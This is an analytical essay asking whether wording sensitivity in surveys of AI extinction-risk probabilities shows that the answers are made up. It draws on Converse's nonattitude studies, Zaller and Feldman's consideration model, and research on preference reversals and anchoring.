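# Does wording sensitivity show that AI risk probabilities are made up on the spot?

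## The question and how it could be tested

Since 2016, researchers have asked AI scientists, professional forecasters and members of the public how likely it is that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Policy debates often cite the results as a single figure for each group, but that figure depends in part on how the question is worded. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. Each respondent who was asked about extinction received one of three questions at random. All three asked about AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power, and they described nearly the same catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 5% for two of the questions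 and 10% for the other.

One response to that doubling is that people whose answers change with the wording never had an answer. Another is that a few percentage points matter little compared with the difference between a researcher who answers 1% and one who answers 50%. It is a mistake to quote the numbers as expert opinion if they reflect no belief, or to dismiss them if they reflect real disagreement.

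### What the survey numbers are

People state a probability, from 0 to 100%, to report how strongly they expect something to happen. For car accidents, they can base it on a count of past cases. Nobody has such a count for extinction by AI, and no accepted theory yields the odds, so forecasters rely on their own judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that probabilities at least let others track who forecasts AI progress well, though that helps less with extinction, since nobody would survive to score the forecasts.

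Even a probability that is a judgement must obey the rule that an event is never more probable than a broader event that includes it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods relies on this rule when it treats a 5% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years as at least a 5% chance over all time.

Surveys then summarize many such numbers with a single figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. A minority of very high answers raises the mean above the median. On the most general of the 2023 extinction questions, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Both figures fairly describe the same answers. Because people like round numbers, a small change in wording can move the median a lot even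 if it changes few answers. Suppose that 51 people in a hundred answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, so the median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises only from 7.45% to 7.55%.

Neither figure measures the spread, which is how far apart the answers to one question lie. If a hundred people all answer 5%, their median is the same as if forty answer zero, twenty answer 5% and forty answer 50%. Researchers usually express spread as a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) or as the interquartile range, which holds the middle 50% of answers. A wider range, such as the middle 90%, includes more of the extreme answers.

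Measuring the effect of wording requires holding everything else constant, which comparisons between separate surveys don't do. The 2026 study also put a version of the general question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. The study lists several possible reasons for the gap between this audience's answers and those of the AI researchers: the audience had chosen to come, it differed from a population of AI researchers, the question contained an extra parenthesis, the audience picked from ranges while the researchers typed a number, and more than two years had passed. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

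A split sample gives different versions of a question to random subsets of the same respondents at the same time. Random assignment makes the subsets alike on average in knowledge, pessimism and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference. The difference isn't necessarily a wording effect, because the versions may ask about different things. For example, people who expect some of the risk to come more than a hundred years from now should give a lower probability for the next hundred years than for a question with no time limit.

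### Three readings of a wording effect

The no-belief reading comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that many people who answer survey questions have no meaningful opinion on the issue and choose among the options almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) recount in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. Survey researchers call such an answer a nonattitude. The case for nonattitudes looks stronger on AI extinction than on most political issues. No one has lived through the event or received feedback on a past guess about it, and only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said that they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Such people will type a number if asked for one, and 5 and 10 come easily to mind. If they had a belief, two ways of asking for it should get the same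 answer. Wide variation between people is consistent with this reading, because people who answer at random also differ from one another.

The real-disagreement reading holds that an imperfect instrument can still measure something real. Two bathroom scales that differ by a kilo will still put a family in the same order of weight. Similarly, a change of wording may raise or lower everyone's answer a little without changing who is more worried than whom. On this view, the median is somewhat arbitrary but the disagreement is real. People who answer 1% and people who answer 50% hold different views about, say, how soon powerful systems will arrive or whether people will be able to control them. AI Impacts makes a related point about the median, noting that four differently worded questions in 2023 all produced medians of 5% or 10%.

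A middle position, the imprecise-belief reading, is that people have a stable belief about AI risk, but one too vague to fix a single number. Someone may be sure that catastrophe is unlikely but far from negligible, and she could answer 3% or 12% without misreporting her belief. When she has to give one figure, small features of the wording determine which. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think very little of these numbers, agree that surely no forecaster has a precise estimate for something so uncertain, only a range. Defenders of this reading could fit it to almost any result by widening the range afterwards, so it has content only if they say beforehand how much a person's answers may vary.

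### Made on the spot, made of nothing, or mistaken

People arguing over these numbers tend to confuse three claims: that respondents worked out the answer when they heard the question, that the answer has no basis, and that the number is wrong. A person can accept any one of these and reject the next.

A man asked how many chairs he owns probably has no total in memory, so he pictures his house and counts. He constructs his answer, and it may depend on the phrasing (a question about "seats" might bring in the sofa), but it rests on good knowledge of his furniture. Something similar seems to hold for political opinions. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) describe a US national survey in which interviewers asked half the respondents to say what came to mind about a policy before they answered. Almost all of them made at least one substantive remark per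 issue, the average was about four, and even the least informed usually managed one or two. Zaller and Feldman found it much harder to tell how much people cared about the points they raised. Still, these respondents had relevant thoughts to draw on when they answered.

People can also construct a probability slowly and carefully. To estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied separate probabilities for a series of premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he warns that the result may depend too much on the number of premises, since people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% for a premise can reach at most 59% with five premises and 35% with ten. A year after publishing the report, Carlsmith added a note that his estimates had shifted and that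 his overall figure was now above 10%. He constructed his number, acknowledged that it might depend on how he divided the argument, and later revised it, but he clearly had beliefs on the subject.

It also doesn't follow that an estimate based on nothing is wrong. If a woman answers 5% because she drew that number from a hat, 5% could still be the figure that the best evidence supports, but her answer gives nobody a reason to believe it. The 2023 survey report notes that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. That is true when the individual guesses contain some information and their errors cancel, but an average of numbers drawn from a hat only reflects which numbers were put in.

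It is hard to say what would make a forecast of a one-off event wrong, because a 5% forecast is compatible with the catastrophe happening or not happening. The most workable sense is that the number departs from what the evidence supports. Grace and colleagues count large wording effects as a sign of inaccuracy in roughly this sense. The inference is sound as far as it goes, because if two versions of a question ask the same thing and produce 5% and 10%, at most one figure can be right. It doesn't depend on whether anyone holds a belief, since people often hold firm, well-considered beliefs that are false.

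Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows how easily the claims get mixed together. They mainly charge that the forecasts are unreliable, but they also write that forecasters can only "make up a number". Their underlying argument is that the forecasts lack justification because there are no comparable past cases and no adequate theory. That argument would still stand if every wording produced the same median. Wording effects are good evidence that people construct their answers and fair evidence that the answers are inaccurate. The existence of a wording effect is not enough to settle the disputed question of whether the answers are based on anything.

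### Five tests

Five comparisons would help. The table gives the result to expect from each if a given reading is true.

| Comparison | No-belief reading | Real-disagreement reading | Imprecise-belief reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording effect against spread | Any size; a small effect proves little, since random answers scatter widely | Small | Small or moderate, within a limit stated beforehand |
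| One person's answers to two wordings | No more alike than two strangers' answers | Close, or shifted by a similar amount for everyone | Different, but inside one personal range |
| One person's answers over time | Little relation | Similar, unless the person has learned something | Drift inside the same range |
| People who have thought more | Much less sensitive to wording, because they have acquired a belief | Low sensitivity in every group | Somewhat less sensitive, as thought narrows the range |
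| Links with other beliefs and conduct | None | Clear links with the number itself | Links with "low" or "high", weak ones with the exact figure |

The simplest test compares the wording effect with the spread of answers, by dividing the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation. Means of 16% and 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points give a ratio of 0.2, which most social scientists would call small. People who think the disagreement is real cite ratios like this, and a large ratio would be evidence against their view. But a small ratio supports them less than it appears to, because the spread may itself be noise. The result also depends on the scale. A fall from 1% to 0.001% is less than one percentage point, which is tiny relative to the spread, but it is a thousandfold change in relative terms.

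Asking each person both versions tests this more directly. Suppose a new wording makes everyone double their answer, so that 2% becomes 4% and 30% becomes 60%. The medians differ by a factor of two, but the respondents stay in the same order, as they would if each had a stable belief and the wording only shifted the scale. If everyone instead picked each answer at random from the same distribution, the medians could match even though nobody had a belief about the risk. The main problem with asking both versions is that respondents may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

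Leaving months between the questions reduces that problem but creates another, because people learn things in the meantime. Zaller and Feldman observe that with only two rounds of interviews, a researcher cannot separate real change from random fluctuation, so at least three are needed. The researcher must also interview the same people each time. The median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes in the AI Impacts survey was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, and a group's median can stay the same while its members change their minds in both directions. Repeated interviews can measure reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people.

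If wording changes people's answers because they have no existing belief about AI risk, it should have less effect on people who have thought more about the subject. Testing this requires comparing how far each group's answers move between wordings. Surveys tend to report the level of the answers, which doesn't test the prediction. In 2023, for example, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Work on political surveys gives some reason to doubt the prediction itself. Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that seemingly irrelevant features of a questionnaire affect all types of respondents, including sophisticated ones. If that holds for AI risk, sensitivity to wording is poor evidence that someone had no belief beforehand.

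Finally, a number that reports a belief should correlate with something else about the person, such as her expectations about AI timelines or the research she chooses to do, whereas random answers would not. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants forecast the risk of extinction from all causes and predicted one another's forecasts. Among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, the fifth who predicted others best estimated a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 and the fifth who predicted worst estimated 7%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Among the subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that those who understand their opponents best give lower estimates of the risk. The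 pattern may instead arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own forecast is far from the group's will also mispredict the group. Correlations like this are informative only when the second measurement doesn't depend on the first.

A split sample alone only lets us compare the wording effect with the spread of answers. Each respondent sees one version once, so the 5% and 10% medians of 2023 do not show that any one researcher would have changed her answer. Asking respondents how much they had already thought about the topic makes it possible to compare wording effects between those who had thought about it more and less, and the AI Impacts survey did ask this. It also asked nearly everyone to divide 100% among five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, which allows a check of one person's answers against each other. The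 check is rough because respondents were told to assume that such AI will exist when answering that question, but not when answering the extinction questions.

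## Opinions people do not have: the nonattitude studies

The best evidence for the no-belief reading comes from a study that asked the same people the same questions three times. The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed a panel of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960 about party loyalties and eight policy issues, including foreign aid, school desegregation and job guarantees. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse compared each person's answers from one interview to the next. On a typical issue, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

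Party loyalty was much steadier than any of the policy views, so respondents were not simply careless. Answers were least steady on the statement that the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". People who follow politics would recognize this as a basic dispute between left and right. Converse thought that most other people considered it only when an interviewer asked about it.

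Respondents could decline to take a side. Smith's review of this research, *Nonattitudes* (1981), quotes the interviewers' introduction, which told respondents that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything. In 1960 the interviewers also asked people whether they had an opinion on power and housing before asking what it was, so everyone who took a side on that question had first said they had an opinion.

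### Sixteen people and three interviews

Answers from 1956 predicted 1960 answers about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people were changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse explained the result with a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time.

Suppose that sixteen people answer a yes-or-no question in all three interviews. Four have a fixed opinion, two on each side, and the other twelve toss a coin each time. Between any two interviews, the four repeat their answer, as do six of the twelve on average, so ten people repeat and six switch. When answers split evenly between yes and no, the correlation between two interviews is the share of people who repeat their answer minus the share who switch, here 10/16 − 6/16, or 0.25. The correlation is the same over two years as over four,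 because the fixed opinions don't change and each coin toss is independent of the others.

Real changes of mind would instead make the correlation fall over time. If all sixteen people had genuine opinions and a random six changed sides in each two-year period, the correlation would again be 0.25 over two years, but over four years it would fall to 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

The black and white model also allows a stricter test. Everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be a coin-tosser, so among those six people the 1958 answer should say nothing about the 1960 answer. The ten who repeated themselves are the four with fixed opinions and six coin-tossers who happened to match. In 1960 the four repeat again and so do three of the six, which gives seven repeats, three switches and a correlation of 0.40. For the power and housing question, where the correlation in the whole sample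 was 0.24, Converse calculated that the model required correlations of 0.00 among the switchers and 0.47 among the repeaters. He found 0.004 and 0.49. (His 0.47 is higher than the 0.40 of the sixteen-person example probably because the real question had five possible answers, so fewer of the people answering at random would have repeated themselves by luck.)

The prediction was unusually close for power and housing, and Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful belief even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. He estimated that less than 20% of adults had a real opinion on power and housing. The other issues fitted less well, and in one case the two correlations were about 0.07 and 0.35. He supposed that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those issues, but admitted that he could not test this decisively.

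The close fit on power and housing is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with fixed opinions could produce the same pattern. Suppose all sixteen people have a fixed opinion, eight on each side, but each answer has a one in four chance of being wrong because the question is vague or the respondent is distracted. In the first two interviews, on average, nine people answer correctly both times, one answers wrongly both times and six do one of each. Ten people therefore repeat their answer and six switch, as before. The third interview also matches, because seven of the ten and three of the six repeat the answer they gave in the second.

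| Correlation | Four have fixed opinions, twelve toss coins | All have fixed opinions, one answer in four is wrong | All have real opinions, six change sides every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 with 1958 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1956 with 1960 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1958 with 1960, among those who switched before 1958 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1958 with 1960, among those who repeated in 1958 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

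The test rules out steady, genuine changes of mind. But at least when a question has two evenly matched sides, it cannot distinguish a population in which three-quarters of people have no opinion from one in which everyone has an opinion but reports it unreliably. In a note, Converse considered a related possibility, that the people answering at random were torn exactly between the two sides. He thought it absurd that one question could be perfectly clear to some people and leave all the rest in perfect conflict, and he added that the data did not require anyone in between. That is correct, but the data fit equally well if everyone is in between, as in the second column of the table.

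### Opinions about laws that did not exist

Other researchers avoided the problem by asking about things nobody could have had an opinion on. In March 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported in *Tide*, a trade magazine, that 70% of respondents had given a view on the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had invented. They chose among four descriptions of the act, ranging from a good move for the United States to worthless, with no "don't know" option.

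Writers on polling still cite the 70% figure, but little evidence supports it. Gill did not report the size or make-up of the sample, or how hard the interviewers had pressed for an answer. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation of the study, found none, and concluded in 1981 that it should count as an anecdote. The better-documented figures that Smith collects are less than half as large. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure laws, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

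Even these figures depend on how easily respondents can decline to answer. On ordinary opinion questions, Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering "don't know" typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, the share who wouldn't place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative rose from 4.7% to 22.4% when interviewers mentioned the option. Smith gives no such comparison for the invented Public Affairs Act, but if the option had a similar effect there, it would have removed most of the opinions people gave about it.

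However, a "don't know" answer does not reliably show that a person has no opinion. In the 1956 and 1960 election surveys, roughly a third to two-fifths of the people who took no side chose an answer meaning that they were unsure or that it depended. They may have thought about the issue a lot and found it hard.

People who gave opinions on unfamiliar laws were often not guessing at random. One of the obscure laws in Schuman and Presser's study was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have inferred from its name that it was a measure against inflation, and to have supported it because they supported such measures. Smith points out that such answers, unlike random ones, could agree with a person's other views and stay the same from one interview to the next. These respondents formed an opinion on the spot from something they really believed,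 but they were wrong about what the law did.

### Vague questions or missing opinions

Achen (1975) analyzed Converse's data again with a model that allowed for vagueness in the questions and answer options. When he estimated this "measurement error" and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared, and he blamed the questions rather than the respondents. Several others reached similar conclusions, including Robert Erikson, who reanalyzed the panel in 1979 and rejected a literal reading of the black and white model.

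The example of the sixteen people shows why a correction of this sort cannot settle the matter. With three interviews, a standard way to estimate reliability is to multiply the two correlations between neighboring interviews and divide by the correlation between the first and the last. If all three correlations are 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.25, or 0.25. This low reliability accounts for all the instability, so the underlying opinions come out as perfectly stable. A researcher would get this result both from the people who report fixed opinions badly, for whom it is correct, and from the group in which twelve people toss coins, for whom it is false, because the method counts all random variation as measurement error.

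Converse had anticipated part of the objection. He searched the interviews for people who had raised an issue unprompted, and found that their answers to the fixed questions on it were substantially steadier than other people's and began to approach the steadiness of party loyalty. Since the wording was the same for everyone, he argued that reliability could not depend on the question alone. The argument is good but incomplete, because people who raise an issue themselves tend to feel strongly about it, and a small error is less likely to push someone with strong views to the other side.

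In 2008 the political scientists Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder argued, on new grounds, that unstable survey answers are due to the questions. If each answer contains random error, averaging a person's answers to several questions on the same subject should cancel some of it. They found that such averages were much steadier than single answers and concluded that stable opinions on broad policy areas are common.

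Freeder, Lenz and Turney reproduced the improvement in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* but disputed what it means. They used a panel that answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between the two years rose from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61 for the average of all four. But they point out that averaging reduces random noise from any source. Someone who guesses on one issue and has firm views on three will also have a fairly steady average.

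They looked instead for a group whose opinions stayed unstable after averaging. In several American and British surveys, respondents had placed the parties or candidates on the same scales as themselves, which showed whether they knew which side took which position. Among people in the 1972–76 panel who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between average positions in the two years was 0.88. Among those who got all four wrong, it was 0.36. If vague questions were the main cause of the instability, the two groups should have been about equally unstable.

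Fewer than forty people in that panel got all four right, so the 0.88 comes from a small sample. But the pattern held across six such scales, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.34. It also held within individuals, since the same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it. General political knowledge had a weaker effect. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation rose only from 0.57 among the least informed fifth to 0.67 among the best informed, which may be why earlier researchers found little difference between well-informed and badly informed voters. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

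Freeder and colleagues' result is hard to explain by bad questions alone, though it faces two objections. The first is that people who know the parties' positions also hold more extreme views, which raises the correlation between their answers over time even if the noise is the same. Freeder and colleagues answer this by showing similar results with measures that don't rely on correlations. The second is that how vague a question is depends on the reader. Someone who knows what Democrats and Republicans say about government health insurance also understands the question better, so her answers may be steadier partly for that reason.

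### Considerations instead of opinions

Zaller and Feldman thought that both camps wrongly assumed a person normally has one opinion per issue. In their view, Converse's critics had done little more than rename the unexplained variation as "error". On the other side, researchers who said that some opinions were more "crystallized" than others could measure this only by the stability it was meant to explain.

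Zaller and Feldman call a reason for favoring one side of an issue a "consideration", and they assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. In their theory, a person answers an interviewer's question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what she has thought about recently, including anything earlier questions raised.

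In this model, people can give different answers at different times without changing their minds. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about government spending, six in favor of more and four in favor of less. If one comes to mind each time someone asks, she will favor more spending 60% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more often than if she flipped a coin. If five come to mind and she goes with the majority, she will favor more spending about 74% of the time and repeat her answer about 61% of the time. People who have thought hard about an issue can recall more considerations, so their answers should be steadier. On Converse's reading, the woman who thinks of one consideration at a time looks almost the same as someone with no opinion, even though she has a stable, mild preference for more spending.

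Zaller and Feldman tested the idea on the 1987 survey, which asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the respondents answered first and then said what they had been thinking. Between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed some sign of conflict, such as remarks on opposite sides. The other half said what came to mind before they answered, and about 75% of them showed such signs. One respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

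The evidence has limits that Zaller and Feldman mostly acknowledge. The staff who classified the remarks disagreed with each other in 10% to 15% of cases. Within each interview, people's remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.4 when the remarks came first and at 0.7 or more when they came afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to recording errors, but it would also appear if people found reasons to fit an answer they had just given. They agree that the correlations alone do not prove that the remarks caused the answers.

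The model does explain the effect of question order, which coin-tossing cannot. During the Cold War, researchers asked half of a sample whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favored, and 73% then said yes to the communist reporters. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind, which would not affect people who answered by tossing a coin.

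Zaller developed the model further in a later book and then reassessed it. He still considers the core of the model sound, but he thinks the book gave too much weight to opinions that surveys draw out and political leaders can shape, and too little to opinions that leaders cannot easily move and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. On this view, a person may give unsteady survey answers and still hold a firm conviction that the question fails to draw out.

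### From voters to AI researchers

Much of what made voters' answers unstable also applies to AI researchers asked about extinction. The question is unfamiliar to many of them, judging by how little they say they have thought about it, and they can do their daily work without an answer. They also face no penalty for a mistake, just as voters faced none for a hasty opinion about electric power. Those who have never considered the question can look for clues in the description of the danger, as people did in the name of the Monetary Control Act.

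The most obvious difference is that these respondents are experts. Converse believed that political elites had much steadier opinions than the public, and guessed that eighteen in twenty congressmen would take the same position two years later. He inferred this from their votes and had not interviewed any congressmen repeatedly. Later studies cited by Freeder and colleagues did find that elites gave steadier answers than the public to the same questions.

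In the study by Freeder and colleagues, knowing many facts about politics made people's answers only moderately steadier, while knowing who stood where on the particular issue made them much steadier. The expertise needed to publish at a machine learning conference may be more like general political knowledge. If so, a researcher who knows the arguments about loss of control and which people make them should give steadier answers than a colleague with equal technical skill who has never followed the debate.

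A researcher's steady answers would not show that her reasoning was good. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether people learn the parties' positions because they care about an issue, or adopt whatever position their party holds. The researcher could likewise take her figure from the people she agrees with and repeat it for years. She would then have a belief about AI risk that a survey could measure reliably, even if she had never weighed the evidence herself.

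Converse's methods do not transfer easily to AI risk probabilities, because the answers are numbers. He counted how many people stayed on the same side of an issue. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 3% one year and 12% the next has called it unlikely both times but has quadrupled her estimate. Whether she counts as stable depends on whether the analyst scores which side of 50% she is on or the figure itself. The amount of agreement to expect by chance is also harder to work out. Random answers to a two-sided question repeat half the time, but with percentages the rate depends on which numbers people choose. If those who are guessing choose equally among 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50, they will repeat an answer one time in five. Research on preference reversals and on how people sample from memory when they judge probabilities deals with numerical answers more directly.

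On the coin-tossing version of the no-belief reading, respondents pick their answers blindly. Smith points out, for surveys in general, that someone who picks blindly because they have no idea what a question means, or no feeling about it, will pick just as blindly when the wording changes. If every AI researcher were like this, random subsets that received different wordings would give the same median, apart from chance. A reliable wording effect is therefore evidence that at least some respondents read the question and used what it said.

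Wording sensitivity does not show whether respondents had a belief beforehand. A person with no prior view can construct one from clues in the question, so the answer changes with the wording. The same can happen to a person with many relevant considerations, because different wordings bring different ones to mind. Smith reports that Schuman and Presser usually found wording effects to be as large among more educated respondents as among less educated ones. Zaller and Feldman's method of asking people what came to mind would do more to identify those with no prior view, because respondents who had only the question to go on would have little to report beyond what it said.

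## Preferences and probabilities built when asked

Psychologists who study choice found the same problem as the survey researchers, but in answers given in dollars. In the 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic of the Oregon Research Institute noticed that people judge a gamble differently depending on how they have to respond. They focus mostly on the chances of winning and losing when they choose between gambles, and mostly on the sums of money when they name a price. It should therefore be possible to design two bets so that the same person picks one but puts a higher price on the other.

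### One pair of bets

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them. In one example pair, the safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. In one experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

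The students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they usually asked more for the long shot, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. A student like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $4. She has lost $3, and the experimenter can repeat the process.

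The students were not simply indifferent, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them. Random error alone can't explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled students who each truly preferred one bet but sometimes reported the wrong one, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If *p* is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, they could use the model to calculate *p*(1 − *p*) from the answers. That product can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when *p* is one half, but the values from the three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Converse's panel results had left open whether people with real opinions were reporting them badly.

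Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. The students' prices for long shots were on average $3.56 above the expected payoff, while their prices for safe bets were 7 cents below it. Choosing has no such starting point, because people can compare the two bets feature by feature. Later work supports the idea that asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. It is less certain that people adjust gradually downward. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies, with 898 participants, of how irrelevant starting numbers affect estimates. The studies failed to confirm an effect of time that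 the adjustment account predicts.

### The economists' replies

These results cast doubt on a basic assumption of economics, that people have an order of preference and act on it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, published in 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, such as that the students might not have had enough money at stake, or might have behaved oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let participants say that they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes further, and one put the money on a desk in front of the participants, with much the same result.

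In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino and found the same effect. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

*The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of this work, explains why the reversals matter for any kind of measurement. Choosing between two bets and pricing them should show the same preference, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale should show the same object to be heavier. But people often choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering the question, so the method of asking helps to create it.

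Slovic's claim covers "beliefs and preferences", but nearly all the evidence he reviews concerns preferences. He also limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, a description that fits human extinction. Even for preferences, a reversal shows only that people do not take both answers from one fixed ranking. Every student in these experiments presumably preferred more money to less and a better chance to a worse one, but they seem to have lacked a settled way of trading one against the other.

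### Arbitrary levels and orderly comparisons

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested to what extent people make up prices when asked. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw determined which answers counted, and students who won had to buy the product with real money.

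| Last two digits of social security number | Average price for a trackball | Average price for a keyboard | Keyboard price divided by trackball price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | 2.3 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 |

The students with the highest numbers offered more than three times as much for each of these products as the students with the lowest. But every group offered about twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, and over 95% of students put a higher price on the keyboard. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an irrelevant number can move the level of people's answers, but the answers still respond sensibly to differences between the things being valued.

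Their explanation resembles the imprecise-belief reading. A student might think that an ordinary wine is worth somewhere between $5 and $30 and a rare one between $10 and $50. If her number is 25, she can't tell from either range whether to buy at that price. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine, she then has to say that the rare wine is worth more than $25 too, because she knows it is better. She had the ranges and the ranking before the experiment, but not the exact prices.

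Another experiment suggests that the first number people see can have lasting effects. Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, participants then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close with experience.

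Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used a random number from a computer instead of a social security number. They asked 78 students what they would pay, and all six correlations between number and price were close to zero, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. A separate team could not reproduce a version of the noise experiment, though Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined new experiments on 392 students with earlier data and found that the effect was generally robust but varied a lot in size. The threefold differences from a single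 class of 55 students should probably not be taken as typical.

Even a weaker effect matters for how to read a survey. An AI researcher could be sure that extinction is more likely over all time than in the next hundred years, and that AI is more dangerous than asteroids, without having any reason to say 5% instead of 10%. Her comparisons would still be informative even though her number was not, so it would be a mistake to dismiss everything she says about AI risk because a different wording changed that number.

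However, coherent arbitrariness gives the real-disagreement reading less support than it might seem to, because that reading relies on comparisons between people, such as the claim that someone who answers 50% is more worried than someone who answers 1%. In the experiment, each student's prices were orderly across products, but the social security numbers distorted comparisons between students. Judging by the correlations, the numbers accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the variation in prices, and someone who didn't know about them would have attributed all of the variation to differences in taste. In the bathroom-scales analogy, the whole family used the same scale. If each person has a separate scale with its own arbitrary error, the readings can't show who is heavier.

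Before answering a question about extinction risk, AI researchers may well have heard a colleague's figure or read a median in the news. Such a number could serve as a starting point, as social security numbers were meant to in anchoring experiments.

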